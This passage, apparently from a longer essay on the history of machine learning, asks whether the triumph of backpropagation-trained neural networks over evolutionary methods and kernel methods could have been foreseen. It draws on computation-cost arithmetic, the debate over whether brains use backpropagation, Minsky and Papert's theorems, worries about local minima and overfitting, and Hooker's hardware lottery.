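He also gives a reason for preferring networks to other kinds of program. Suppose that every unit combines the outputs of two units in the layer below. A calculation 20 layers deep, written out in full as a branching expression, has about a million parts at its base. A network of 20,000 units, arranged in 20 layers of 1,000, can carry out a thousand such calculations because they share intermediate results. This is an advantage over branching expressions of the sort Koza evolved, but it doesn't help in choosing between gradients and evolution, because an evolved network shares intermediate results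 in the same way.

Cannell claims that "connectionists", who respected the brain and expected simple learning rules to scale, drew the right conclusion early, while "formalists", who preferred mathematical clarity and elaborate designs, did not. He counts Moravec and Kurzweil among the connectionists' inspirations and rightly credits them with getting the timing roughly correct. But Moravec preferred specialised designs and Kurzweil combined several methods, so they don't fit the side on which Cannell puts them. In 2015, three years after AlexNet and two years before the transformer, Cannell himself predicted that deep learning would keep improving with scale, which many experts then doubted. That was a good forecast, but of a later event than the one at issue here.

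In 2022 he reduced the idea to a formula. The capability of a system, whether a brain or an artificial network, is roughly proportional to

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations in each cycle and T is the number of cycles of training. For a honey bee, he takes a billion synapses working 100 times a second for the million seconds until the bee matures, which makes 10¹⁷ operations. His figures are 10¹¹ for a roundworm, 5 × 10¹⁷ for AlexNet, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a human being. Sorted by P, the list runs from the worm to the human in a sensible order, and Cannell extended the trend to give a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

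Cannell acknowledges that he is "postdicting", or explaining results already known, and the fit is looser than the neat order suggests. Nobody can say whether a network that labels photographs is more capable than a bee. Cannell multiplies the human total by about 100 because most of the brain's synapses are idle at any moment, while a typical artificial network uses all its connections. Without that factor, the human total is about 10²³, which is less than GPT-3's. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person, and Cannell explains its failure to build a civilisation by its shorter childhood and duller surroundings. But his formula does not include surroundings or improvements in algorithms.

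Cannell's last and most instructive entry is the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They did the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times a human lifetime's worth, and learned nothing. His formula applies only to systems with a sufficiently flexible and efficient learning algorithm. Someone who believed the formula in 1990 would still have faced the hard problem of finding out which algorithms met that condition.

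### Whether brains use backpropagation

The argument from biology would support backpropagation as well as neural networks if the brain learned that way, but most neuroscientists who considered the question in the 1980s thought it did not. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in *Nature* in 1989 that backpropagation would require information to travel rapidly backwards along the fibres that carry a neuron's output, which he thought very unlikely.

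The essay *Brains and backprop* collects the main objections, with replies that Hinton gave in a later talk:

| Objection | Hinton's reply |
|---|---|
| The brain learns mostly without a teacher who supplies the right answer. | It can predict its own input, or use context. Someone who hears "She scromed him with the frying pan" learns something about "scrom" without a dictionary. |
| Neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, but backpropagation needs graded numbers. | The average rate of random spikes can stand for a graded number. |
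| One neuron cannot signal both what it has detected and how it should change. | Its level of activity could carry the first signal, and the rate at which that level changes could carry the second. |
| The error must travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, and the brain has no such matching pairs. | Matching pairs may be unnecessary. |

For years Hinton had no answer to the last objection. Then, in work published in 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent the error backwards through connections with fixed random strengths. Although this should have garbled the error signal, the network's forward connections gradually adjusted during training until the random feedback changed them in roughly useful directions. On the tasks they tried, the network learned about as well as it did with ordinary backpropagation.

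That result removed the strictest form of the objection but didn't show what brains do. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton and Lillicrap, tested several such biologically plausible methods on harder image problems, and the methods did much worse than backpropagation, especially on ImageNet. Lillicrap, Hinton and others argued in 2020 that the brain might still approximate backpropagation by using differences in neural activity as its error signals. A commenter on *Brains and backprop* noted that the brain could also follow a gradient by estimating it in some way other than backpropagation. Whether it does so is still unsettled.

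Crick's doubt also mattered less for engineering than it seemed to. As *Brains and backprop* points out, animals never evolved wheels, probably because a freely turning axle is hard to grow in small useful steps, yet wheels work very well. Backpropagation could likewise have been impossible for neurons and ideal for chips, so doubting it as a theory of the brain was no reason to reject it as a way to train machines. For the same reason, a believer in neural networks could not cite the brain as proof that backpropagation would scale.

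Before 2012, someone who reasoned strictly from biology would have arrived at the same idea as Good, a large network that learns by a local rule like Hebb's. Hinton's views show how separate the question of how the brain learns had become from the question of how to train artificial networks. The problem of matching connections led him to abandon the idea that the brain could do backpropagation for about a decade, until Lillicrap's result revived it. During that decade, he helped build AlexNet and train it with backpropagation.

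## The view that the mathematics already favoured gradients

Engineers could work out on paper how much computation backpropagation needs without knowing how brains learn. Anyone able to do that calculation could therefore have seen part of the case for gradients, which is a possible reply to Yudkowsky's view that only a few specialists could have named the method. A black-box search runs a network and gets back one number, the score. Backpropagation takes as much computation as a few runs and gives one number for every parameter. The difference is small for a network with ten parameters, but with a million, backpropagation gives a few hundred thousand times as many numbers for the same computation, and the advantage grows with the size of the network. On this view, anyone who expected networks to become large should have expected people to train them with gradients.

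### All the slopes for the price of a few runs

The obvious way to measure a slope is to nudge one parameter, run the network again and see how much the loss changes. Doing this for all *n* parameters takes *n* + 1 runs, including one without any nudge, so a single step of gradient descent on a network with a million parameters would take 1,000,001 runs.

Backpropagation avoids this by working backwards through the calculation and reusing its intermediate results. For example, a program can compute 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 in three multiplications, which give 6, then 30, then 210. To find the slope for each number, meaning how fast the answer changes as that number changes, backpropagation starts from the last multiplication. That was 30 × 7, so the slope for the 7 is 30 and the slope for the 30 is 7. The 30 came from 6 × 5, so the slope for the 5 is 7 × 6 = 42 and the slope for the 6 is 7 × 5 = 35.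 The 6 came from 2 × 3, so the slope for the 3 is 35 × 2 = 70 and the slope for the 2 is 35 × 3 = 105.

Each multiplication on the way forward leads to at most two on the way back. Computing the answer and all its slopes therefore takes at most three times as many multiplications as computing the answer alone, whether there are four inputs or four million. The same is true of an ordinary layer in a neural network. For each training example, each weight requires one multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back, one to find the weight's slope and one to pass the error to the layer below.

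Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that if a program computes a function by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, then the function and all its partial derivatives can be computed together with at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as the function alone, or four times as many operations if additions and subtractions count too. They called the inequality "simple but surprising". They used it to study how hard problems in algebra are, showing for instance that inverting a matrix is not much harder than computing its determinant, and didn't discuss learning.

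Networks often use functions outside that proof, such as exponentials, but the result also holds for them. The computer scientist Sham Kakade, crediting Baur and Strassen and a 1989 paper by Andreas Griewank, writes in lecture notes that computing all the slopes takes at most five times as long as running the function. The main drawback is memory use, because the program has to keep intermediate results until the backward pass needs them.

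### What random perturbations can recover

An evolution strategy estimates the gradient without a backward pass. Let *w* be the list of *n* parameters, *L*(*w*) the loss and *g* the gradient. The algorithm draws a list *ε* of *n* random numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and measures the loss at *w* + *σε*, where *σ* is a small number that sets the size of the perturbation. For small *σ*,

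*L*(*w* + *σε*) − *L*(*w*) ≈ *σ*(*g*₁*ε*₁ + *g*₂*ε*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*ε*ₙ)

Dividing by *σ* and multiplying by *ε*₁ gives *g*₁*ε*₁² plus terms such as *g*₂*ε*₂*ε*₁. Over many draws, *ε*₁² averages 1 and *ε*₂*ε*₁ averages 0, so everything disappears except *g*₁. The same trick works for every other parameter. With *m* perturbations, the estimate is

*ĝ* = the average over the *m* perturbations of *ε* × [*L*(*w* + *σε*) − *L*(*w*)] / *σ*

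Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive the estimator more generally. They ask how the average score of a cloud of perturbed networks changes as the cloud's centre moves. Their derivation doesn't require the loss to be smooth. They also don't subtract *L*(*w*), though subtracting it would remove a good deal of noise without changing the estimate on average.

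The estimate is right on average, yet any single one can be badly wrong. The noise looks the same from every direction, so we can choose axes that make *g* point along the first. One perturbation then gives the estimate |*g*|*ε*₁*ε*, where |*g*| is the length of the gradient, and its squared length is |*g*|²*ε*₁²(*ε*₁² + *ε*₂² + … + *ε*ₙ²). The average of *ε*₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other *n* − 1 products averages 1, for a total of (*n* + 2)|*g*|². Of this, |*g*|² is the true gradient and the remaining (*n* + 1)|*g*|² is noise. Averaging *m* perturbations divides the noise by *m*, so

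expected squared length of *ĝ* = |*g*|² × (1 + (*n* + 1)/*m*)

The part of *ĝ* that lies along the true gradient has an average length of |*g*|. Dividing this by the typical length of *ĝ* gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is about √(*m*/(*m* + *n* + 1)). A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. For a network with a million parameters, the formula gives:

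| Perturbations | Cosine with the true gradient | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 89.9° |
| 100 | 0.01 | 89.4° |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 84.3° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 100,000,000 | 0.995 | 5.7° |

### A bowl with a million dimensions

A poor direction does not matter much if a few extra steps can make up for it. To see how many it takes, let the loss be a perfectly round bowl,

*L*(*w*) = ½(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

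with *n* = 1,000,000. The slope for each parameter equals the parameter itself. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore subtracts every parameter from itself and reaches the bottom in one step, at the price of about five runs.

If the evolution strategy takes a step of size *η* along its estimate, the expected loss is multiplied by

1 − 2*η* + *η*²(1 + (*n* + 1)/*m*)

The second term is the progress along the gradient, and the third is mostly the loss added by noise. The loss falls most per step when *η* = *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1), which multiplies it by 1 − *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). With one perturbation per step, each measurement reduces the remaining loss by about a millionth. Cutting the loss a hundredfold therefore takes about *n* × ln 100 measurements, or 4.6 million.

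Larger populations don't reduce the total number of measurements. With 10,000 perturbations per step, the strategy needs 463 steps, which is again about 4.6 million. Splitting each step's measurements among many computers saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

Randomness is not the main problem either, because a million unrelated slopes take about a million measurements to find, however one arranges the nudges. Nudging the parameters one at a time would still take 1,000,001 runs to find the whole gradient, although a single step would then reach the bottom of the bowl.

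The round bowl is the easiest case for gradient descent, which needs many steps on a real loss. But the penalty also appears in a network that learns. In 2003 Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated it exactly for a one-layer network with *N* inputs and *M* outputs that learns from random examples to copy a "teacher" network of the same shape. They compared gradient descent with weight perturbation, which adds noise to all *NM* weights, and node perturbation, which adds noise only to the *M* outputs.

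| Method | Share of the error that each example removes, at the best step size |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1/*N* |
| Node perturbation | 1/(*NM*) |
| Weight perturbation | 1/(*N*²*M*) |

Weight perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of weights. Simulations with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, and so 500 weights, matched the predicted curves. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny later proved a more general result for convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. They proved that methods that measure the slope along random directions need at most about as many times more steps than comparable gradient methods as there are parameters. The slowdown may be smaller on some problems.

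Werfel and colleagues also found that gradient descent, node perturbation and weight perturbation learn at the same speed if their step sizes are equal and small enough, because sideways movement has almost no effect on the loss when the steps are tiny. Gradient descent is faster because it can take much larger steps before learning fails. In a two-layer network with ten units in each layer, raising the step size tenfold made weight perturbation fail, and raising it tenfold again made node perturbation fail too, while gradient descent continued to learn.

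Their result contradicted that of the engineer Gert Cauwenberghs, who had argued in 1993 that the maximum learning speed falls only with the square root of the number of dimensions. For a million weights, the penalty would then be a factor of a thousand rather than a million. So even specialists still disagreed about the size of the penalty seven years after backpropagation became widely known. Either figure would have been a good reason to use gradients in a large network.

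### What people wrote in 1961 and the 1980s

The arithmetic counts as evidence of foresight only if people did it before they knew the outcome. Minsky described nearly the same estimator in 1961. A machine adds a small random "jitter" to each input of a black box, correlates the jitter with the output and slowly shifts each input in the direction that seems to help. He knew that the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and he called this the method's "great virtue" because he was comparing it with exhaustive search, where every added variable multiplies the work. He also assumed that nobody had a mathematical description of the black box, so differentiation was impossible. Proportional growth looked poor only after people had a method whose computation, measured in runs of the network, does not grow with the number of parameters.

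By 1988, Le Cun, Galland and Hinton had written in *GEMINI* that learning by random perturbation is "inefficient but simple to implement in hardware", and that backpropagation is much more efficient but needs more complex hardware. Their reasoning is the same as in the bowl example. The algorithm must either perturb units one at a time or perturb them together and, for each unit, average away the noise from the others.

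They tried to find a middle way. GEMINI adds noise only to the first hidden layer, watches how the noise spreads through the later layers, and solves a set of equations in each layer to work out how much every unit contributed to the change in error. They tested it on sixty images of handwritten digits, using a network with 1,226 weights and biases and 80 hidden units. The choices for that network were:

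| Method | Extra work for each training image |
|---|---|
| Perturb every weight in turn | 1,226 forward passes |
| Perturb every hidden unit in turn | 80 forward passes |
| GEMINI, as tested | 64 forward passes |
| Backpropagation | 1 backward pass |

GEMINI classified all sixty images correctly after 11 rounds of training, compared with 10 for backpropagation. Its estimated gradient was within about 20 degrees of the true one in the later layers and 50 degrees in the first. That is a good estimate from 64 perturbations, but each round took many times more computation than a round of backpropagation. Le Cun and colleagues knew this, but thought the method could still be worthwhile on analog or optical chips, which might run a network forwards very quickly but be unable to run it backwards.

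A year later, Hinton (1989) made the argument more generally in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*. He reviewed methods that vary many local quantities at random and correlate each with one overall reward. He judged them "very inefficient" for more than a few variables, because the number of trials needed grows with the number of variables, even when each contributes independently to the reward. He compared the method to everyone in the United States trying to find out whether they had done a useful day's work by watching the gross national product from day to day.

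The same chapter of the review covers genetic algorithms, and Hinton showed that one version is exactly equivalent to a reward-correlating method he had just described, with survival as the reward. In this version, each candidate is a string of 0s and 1s, and a child takes each digit from a different, randomly chosen parent. After selection, the proportion of 1s in each position becomes the proportion among the survivors. A digit spreads if it tends to appear in successful candidates, but the effects of all the other digits obscure whether it does. When each child has only two parents, the population also preserves useful combinations of digits, which is the benefit Holland had claimed for crossover.

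Hinton wrote that Holland had shown genetic algorithms to be effective for a large class of problems, and that a hybrid of genetic search and hill-climbing worked better than either alone. He did not say that genetic algorithms are far too inefficient to train large networks, though it would have been a short step. The closest he came to a complaint about speed is in a footnote on the idea that evolution selects a network's architecture and learning does the rest, where he observed that how evolution would do this "in reasonable time is usually unspecified".

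In 1989, Montana and Davis recommended genetic search for the same networks in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*. They argued that no training method reliably found nearly the best weights in a fairly short time, and that genetic algorithms were good at searching large, complex spaces for them. Their case rested on the quality of the final weights, which can't be judged from how much computation a gradient takes.

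Hinton's review therefore gives a reason for a forecast but doesn't make one. In its conclusion, Hinton says only that ways to make learning time grow more slowly "may be developed", and that attempts at hard tasks such as speech recognition "may actually succeed". He had good reason to be cautious, because the total computation needed for training is the computation per step multiplied by the number of steps, and Baur and Strassen's theorem limits only the computation per step. Hinton considered slow convergence the most serious practical problem with backpropagation, and he called for faster and better-generalising methods before anyone applied it to larger, more realistic tasks. If the number of steps had grown exponentially with the size of the task, efficient gradients would have been useless for large problems, even though they would still have needed less computation than random perturbations.

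### When a slope is missing or useless

The argument assumes that the loss has a slope, but in some problems, such as evolving Koza's programs, it had none. Other problems had a slope that nobody could calculate. Le Cun and colleagues gave the example of a network controlling a robot arm without information about how the arm responds to commands. Their method, GEMINI, learned to position a simulated arm without that information.

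But people can often redesign a problem so that it has a gradient. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) mentions the example of attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of its input a network uses. "Hard" attention picks some parts and ignores the rest, and ordinary gradient descent cannot train this all-or-nothing choice. "Soft" attention, which became the central component of the transformer, takes a weighted mixture of all the parts, and its weights can change smoothly. Someone who took the arithmetic seriously in 1990 might have guessed that researchers would prefer systems they could differentiate, since the advantage of using gradients grows with every added parameter.

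A slope can also exist but give no useful direction. Minsky thought false peaks were a lesser problem than "mesas", large flat regions where a small change in a parameter usually has either no effect or a very large one. The gradient is zero almost everywhere on such a surface. Evolution strategies have an advantage here because they follow the slope of the average loss over a neighbourhood. Take a single parameter *w* whose loss is 1 below zero and 0 above it. At *w* = −0.5 the true slope is zero, so gradient descent stays where it is. If the random perturbations have *σ* = 0.5, about 16% of them cross the edge and score 0. The average loss is therefore about 0.84 and falls at a rate of about 0.48 as *w* increases, so an evolution strategy will move in the right direction.

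It is less clear how much this helps a large network. A perturbation that changes each of *n* parameters by about *σ* moves the network a distance of about *σ*√*n*, so *σ* has to shrink as networks grow to keep the perturbed network similar to the original. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if *σ* shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the ordinary gradient, even for some losses that have jumps elsewhere. In that case the strategy only measures the local slope, and it uses a lot of computation to do so.

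The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the low points that gradient descent reaches are good ones. Many people feared they were not, though Hinton reported in 1989 that networks with a few spare units rarely got stuck in poor ones. This finding came from small experiments, and no theorem at the time guaranteed it for large networks.

### Effective dimension

The penalty for a million parameters can be less than a million. In the round bowl, a sideways step in any direction raises the loss equally fast. If the loss instead barely changes in most directions, the random part of each step does little harm, and the strategy can take larger steps.

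We can measure this by the curvature in each direction, which is how quickly the slope changes as one moves along it. Gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction. The damage from random noise depends on the sum of all the curvatures, since the noise goes in every direction. The ratio of the two,

*r* = (sum of all curvatures) / (largest curvature)

is a common definition of effective dimension, or effective rank. For a bowl-shaped loss, the guaranteed progress from one random measurement is smaller than that from one gradient step by a factor of about *r* + 2. When the bowl is perfectly round, *r* = *n* and the penalty is the one found above. Now suppose that 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 999,900 have a curvature of 0.0001. The sum is about 200, so the penalty is about 200, although the network still has a million parameters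 and a random perturbation is still almost at right angles to the gradient.

Werfel and colleagues noted in 2003 that their analysis was a kind of worst case, and that perturbation methods would do relatively better on problems that are "effectively lower-dimensional". Twenty years later, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues used this idea to explain why they could fine-tune language models with billions of parameters by perturbation. Fine-tuning is brief further training that adapts a trained model to a new task. Their method tries one random direction per step, which would be hopelessly slow if the slowdown grew in proportion to the number of parameters. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the slowdown depends on the effective rank of the curvature rather than the number of parameters, and argued that this rank is low in a model that has already learned a great deal.

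Training from scratch appears to be different. Sarkar and colleagues found that it needed large populations, so methods that use a single direction are unsuitable. This fits the idea that a network must learn many unrelated things at first, while later adjustments involve only a few directions, but other differences between the two tasks might explain the result.

Nobody in 1989 could have known the effective dimension of a network with a billion parameters, so a careful forecaster would have allowed that the penalty might be a few hundred or many millions. The ranking of the two methods was much easier to predict than the size of the gap. Measuring the loss on both sides of a random perturbation takes two runs, and a gradient takes the equivalent of at most about five. On a smooth loss, the penalty would have to fall below about two and a half before random measurements needed less computation,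 and the formula *r* + 2 never gives less than three. Memory, communication between machines and the type of chip can still reverse the ranking, as Le Cun and colleagues hoped they would.

### Evolution that approaches gradient descent

Some evolutionary algorithms become gradient descent in the limit, which complicates the idea of two rival methods. Kucharavy and colleagues studied a simple class, inspired by population genetics, in which an algorithm tries random changes to a network, scores each one separately and keeps the best. It never averages the changes or combines parents, so the class excludes evolution strategies and genetic algorithms with crossover. They proved that on a smooth loss with a slope, as the number of candidates goes to infinity and the size of the changes goes to zero, the result approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from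 a small batch of examples. This happens because the loss looks like a tilted plane very close to the current network, and the best of a great many nearby points lies directly downhill.

The number of candidates matters a lot in practice. Kucharavy and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that a random change points within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 45 degrees, the chance is 1 in 4 with two parameters, about 1 in 130 with ten, and about 1 in 10¹⁶ with a hundred. About half of all very small changes lower the loss a little, so a random change can be useful without pointing so nearly downhill. But keeping only the best change discards most of the information in the others. With a million parameters, the best of a thousand random changes typically has a cosine of 0.003 with the downhill direction. Averaging all thousand, weighted by their scores, gives 0.03.

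This equivalence weakens the argument that evolution can find better solutions than gradient descent. If selection with small mutations moves toward the same solutions, the choice between the two methods in that setting depends on how much computation each needs. Evolution still has distinct advantages when mutations are large, when the loss has no gradient, or when crossover combines parts that work independently. The calculation for large, smooth networks doesn't cover these cases.

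### A forecast with a condition

The mathematics supports the forecast that if people build capable machines from large networks with a differentiable loss, they will train them by gradient descent rather than evolution. Someone could have made this forecast with good reasons from 1986, when backpropagation became widely known. The main reason was in print by 1988, and anyone who had read Hinton's review could have reached the forecast with simple arithmetic.

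The success of large neural networks was harder to foresee. Being able to compute gradients efficiently is no reason to prefer large networks to expert systems, which do not learn from a loss, or to kernel methods, whose training problem computers could already solve reliably. Nor does it establish how many steps a large network needs, how good its answers will be or when computers will be fast enough to find out. A reader of the 1988 and 1989 papers could reasonably have concluded that evolution would lose to backpropagation at training large neural networks, and still have doubted that such networks would ever be very useful.

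## The view that doubt was reasonable and the outcome depended on chance

In 1990, someone who doubted that large neural networks would ever be very useful could cite published theorems and the field's disappointing record. If those doubts were reasonable given the evidence at the time, the people who backed networks were partly lucky. Some writers also argue that the outcome itself depended on luck, especially on the kind of chips that other industries happened to need. This is a separate claim, because people can have good reasons to doubt something that was bound to happen.

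### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known objection comes from Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). For example, a single unit with two inputs cannot compute exclusive-or, which requires it to output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The unit outputs 1 whenever the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The threshold must be above zero so that two 0s produce a 0. Each weight must reach the threshold by itself so that either input alone produces a 1. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

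An extra unit that detects when both inputs are 1 solves the problem, because it can subtract 2 from the sum. Minsky and Papert asked how many points such extra units would have to examine as pictures grew. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) works through their proofs. The machines Minsky and Papert studied have a layer of fixed units, each of which examines some of the points in a picture, and one output unit that adds up their outputs using learned weights. To decide whether the number of black points is odd, the parity task, at least one unit has to examine every point. The weights also become enormous. With 30 points, some weight must be at least 2²⁹, or about 540 million, for the totals for odd and even pictures to differ by at least one. Deciding whether a figure is a single connected piece is also hard for these machines. In a rectangle of 10,000 by 101 points, some unit has to examine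 at least 50 of them, and the number grows with the picture. Yet a simple program that moves around the picture and stores two positions can do this task.

The theorems are correct, but they apply only to machines whose first layer is fixed. Minsky and Papert said little about networks that learn in several layers. They gave "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. In the doctoral thesis *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, which draws on interviews with the participants, Olazaran (1991) identifies this as the weakest point of their case. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, had attacked it in a 1970 review. A careful reader could therefore have seen at the time that the proofs did not settle the question of multilayer networks, although Block could not offer a way to train them.

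Bottou (2017), in *Foreword, Perceptrons*, thinks it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert understood than whether they ended research on neural networks. They understood, for example, that a method can do well on one task and terribly on another that looks no harder.

### The warning about scale

By 1988 backpropagation could train networks with several layers, but mostly on very small problems. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, noted that a network built by Rumelhart and colleagues needed 2,232 presentations of examples to learn exclusive-or. Another of their networks needed 45,200 to learn parity with four inputs, about twenty times as many for two more inputs. If each further pair of inputs had multiplied the number by twenty again, parity with 20 inputs would have taken about 10¹⁵ presentations. Papert warned that networks "scale very badly". In a new edition of *Perceptrons*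 that year, he and Minsky wrote that hill-climbing, which includes gradient descent, "almost always became impractical for problems of larger sizes and complexities".

The doubters were largely right about parity. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that gradient descent makes almost no progress on large parity problems when it has to discover which inputs count, because the gradient is nearly the same whichever inputs those are. But parity is unusual because changing any relevant input reverses the correct output, whereas changing one pixel in a photograph rarely changes what the photograph shows.

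Evidence from a more natural task appeared within a year. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network on 7,291 handwritten digits from American envelopes, and it misread only 5% of about 2,000 new ones. A sceptic could still answer that tiny images of digits were much simpler than photographs. By 1989 there was reason to doubt the objection about scale, but refuting it would take much larger experiments.

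Minsky's standard also depended on the price of computing. He told Olazaran that in the 1960s an "efficient" method meant one that took a few thousand trials, but that a million was no longer so bad. Anyone who expected computers to keep improving could have predicted that the standard would relax.

### Local minima and a proof of hardness

Many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in a poor local minimum of the loss. Minsky gave this as one reason he had dismissed an early version of backpropagation. In 1989 Martin Brady and colleagues constructed small problems on which backpropagation failed, even though Rosenblatt's older procedure for a single layer was guaranteed to solve them.

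Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a more general result in 1988. They considered a network with any number of inputs but only three units, two hidden and one for the output, each of which outputs 0 or 1. They proved that deciding whether any choice of weights classifies a given set of training examples correctly is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that always solves such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and finding one would lead to similar methods for thousands of other famously hard problems. Training a network with a million units might have seemed hopeless when even three were this hard to train.

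The proof has little bearing on ordinary training, however. It concerns the worst possible examples, which Blum and Rivest built by translating another hard problem into training data. It also requires a network of fixed size to fit the data perfectly, whereas engineers accept a good fit and can add units. Blum and Rivest themselves gave an example in which switching to a more powerful network made training easier, and they left open the case of the smooth units that backpropagation uses. A reader of the paper could have seen these limits in 1988.

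The explanation of why local minima cause so little trouble came later. At a point where the gradient is zero, the loss may rise in some directions and fall in others, like the ground at a mountain pass. Training can still reduce the loss from such a saddle point, whereas at a local minimum the loss rises in every direction. If the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, it would rise in all 100 directions of a network with 100 parameters about once in 10³⁰ cases. The directions in a real network are not independent, so this only illustrates the idea. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues supported the idea with results from physics on random surfaces and with experiments on small networks. Where the loss was high, the points of zero gradient were mostly saddles, and the minima tended to have a low loss.

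Sejnowski (2020), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, adds that a large network has a great many good solutions, so training is like searching "a haystack of needles". He had worked on networks since the early 1980s, and recalls that training rarely got trapped even then. A recollection after three decades is weak evidence, but Hinton had reported much the same in print in 1989. That year Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik also proved that networks with one hidden layer of linear units have saddle points but no poor local minima. Linear units are too simple to be of much use, so this was only a hint about real networks. By 1990 the evidence was already starting to suggest that local minima were less of a problem than feared, at least for networks with more units than they needed.

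### Too many parameters

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, accidents included, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the 1960s, sets limits on how bad it can get. In 1989 Eric Baum and David Haussler applied the theory to neural networks and derived a rule of thumb for the number of training examples:

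examples needed ≈ number of weights / acceptable error rate

An error rate of 10% therefore requires ten examples per weight. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, so under this rule it needed 600 million images, but it had only 1.2 million. The Bell Labs network had 9,760 adjustable weights and a 5% error rate, so it needed about 195,000 digits, 27 times as many as it had.

The rule fails because it guards against the worst possible data. A network that breaks it has no guarantee of doing well, but it may still do well. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 how little such limits explain about large networks. They gave random labels to 50,000 small images, and standard networks memorised every label, which could not help them with new images. The same networks generalised well when the labels were true. Their capacity to memorise was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the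 difference.

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues later found that as a model grows, its error on new examples often falls and then rises, as the textbooks taught, until the model is about large enough to fit all its training data. Beyond that size, the error unexpectedly falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Someone who tried only small and medium-sized models would therefore have seen the rise in error that the theory predicted. Researchers still disagree about the full explanation, though training seems to favour relatively simple solutions among the many that fit the data.

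Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 that a network's error on new examples can depend on the size of its weights instead of their number, so a very large network with small weights may avoid overfitting. After that, theorists had no firm reason to expect large networks to overfit, though they still had no good reason to expect them to succeed.

### Why kernel methods looked like the better bet

Kernel methods avoided both problems. Their training has a single best solution, while a network's result varied with its random starting weights and with many choices that researchers made by trial and error. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between them. Vapnik and others had proved limits on the error of a classifier with a wide margin.

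Support vector machines also gave good results. In a 1998 comparison on a standard set of handwritten digits, LeCun and colleagues' best single network and a support vector machine both misread 0.8%. Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf reduced the error rate for support vector machines to 0.56% in 2002, and a year later Patrice Simard and colleagues reached 0.4% with a network. With scores so close, it was sensible to prefer support vector machines, which were easier to use and came with proofs.

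The disadvantages of kernels appear with larger and more varied data. Standard kernel training compares every pair of examples, which means 3.6 billion comparisons for 60,000 digits and 1.4 trillion for AlexNet's images. The time needed for one pass of training a network grows only in proportion to the number of examples. A kernel's designer also has to choose the measure of similarity in advance, whereas a network can learn which features matter. Anyone could have calculated the number of comparisons in 1995, and Yoshua Bengio and LeCun argued in 2007 that fixed kernels would need far too many examples for complicated tasks, but researchers with a few thousand examples had little reason to care about either problem.

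The most popular kernel for support vector machines implicitly gives each example infinitely many features, so the machine has infinitely many possible weights. Its users trusted it anyway, because the margin kept overfitting under control. They already knew that counting parameters was a poor test, so using it against networks was inconsistent. That inconsistency was visible throughout and should have made them slower to raise the objection.

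### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles complicated instructions well, but it is slow at this work because the data must pass through a narrow channel from memory. A new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and the neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s never found enough buyers. Researchers therefore had to wait for graphics processors, which do many simple multiplications at once and which companies developed for video games and animation.

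Hooker compares two versions of a network that learned to recognise cats. Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and Hooker says a team did the same job a year later with two cores and four graphics processors. That team, Adam Coates and colleagues, actually reported using three machines with four graphics processors each, which is still far fewer than Google's thousand machines.

Large labelled datasets were a similar piece of luck. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet from photographs on the web and paid tens of thousands of people online to check the labels. They did not build it for neural networks, and the winners of its first two contests combined hand-designed features with support vector machines.

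Without video games, deep learning would still have come, but probably later. Google's network learned on ordinary processors. Replacing a thousand machines with three cuts the number of machines by a factor of about 330, and if ordinary processors doubled in power every two years, they would take about 17 years to match that. This figure is rough because neither team set out to measure the advantage of graphics chips, but it suggests that the chips brought success forward by a decade or more for a university laboratory, and by less for a rich company. Success also didn't depend on one team having the idea, since Hooker cites several groups that tried neural networks on graphics chips between 2004 and 2010.

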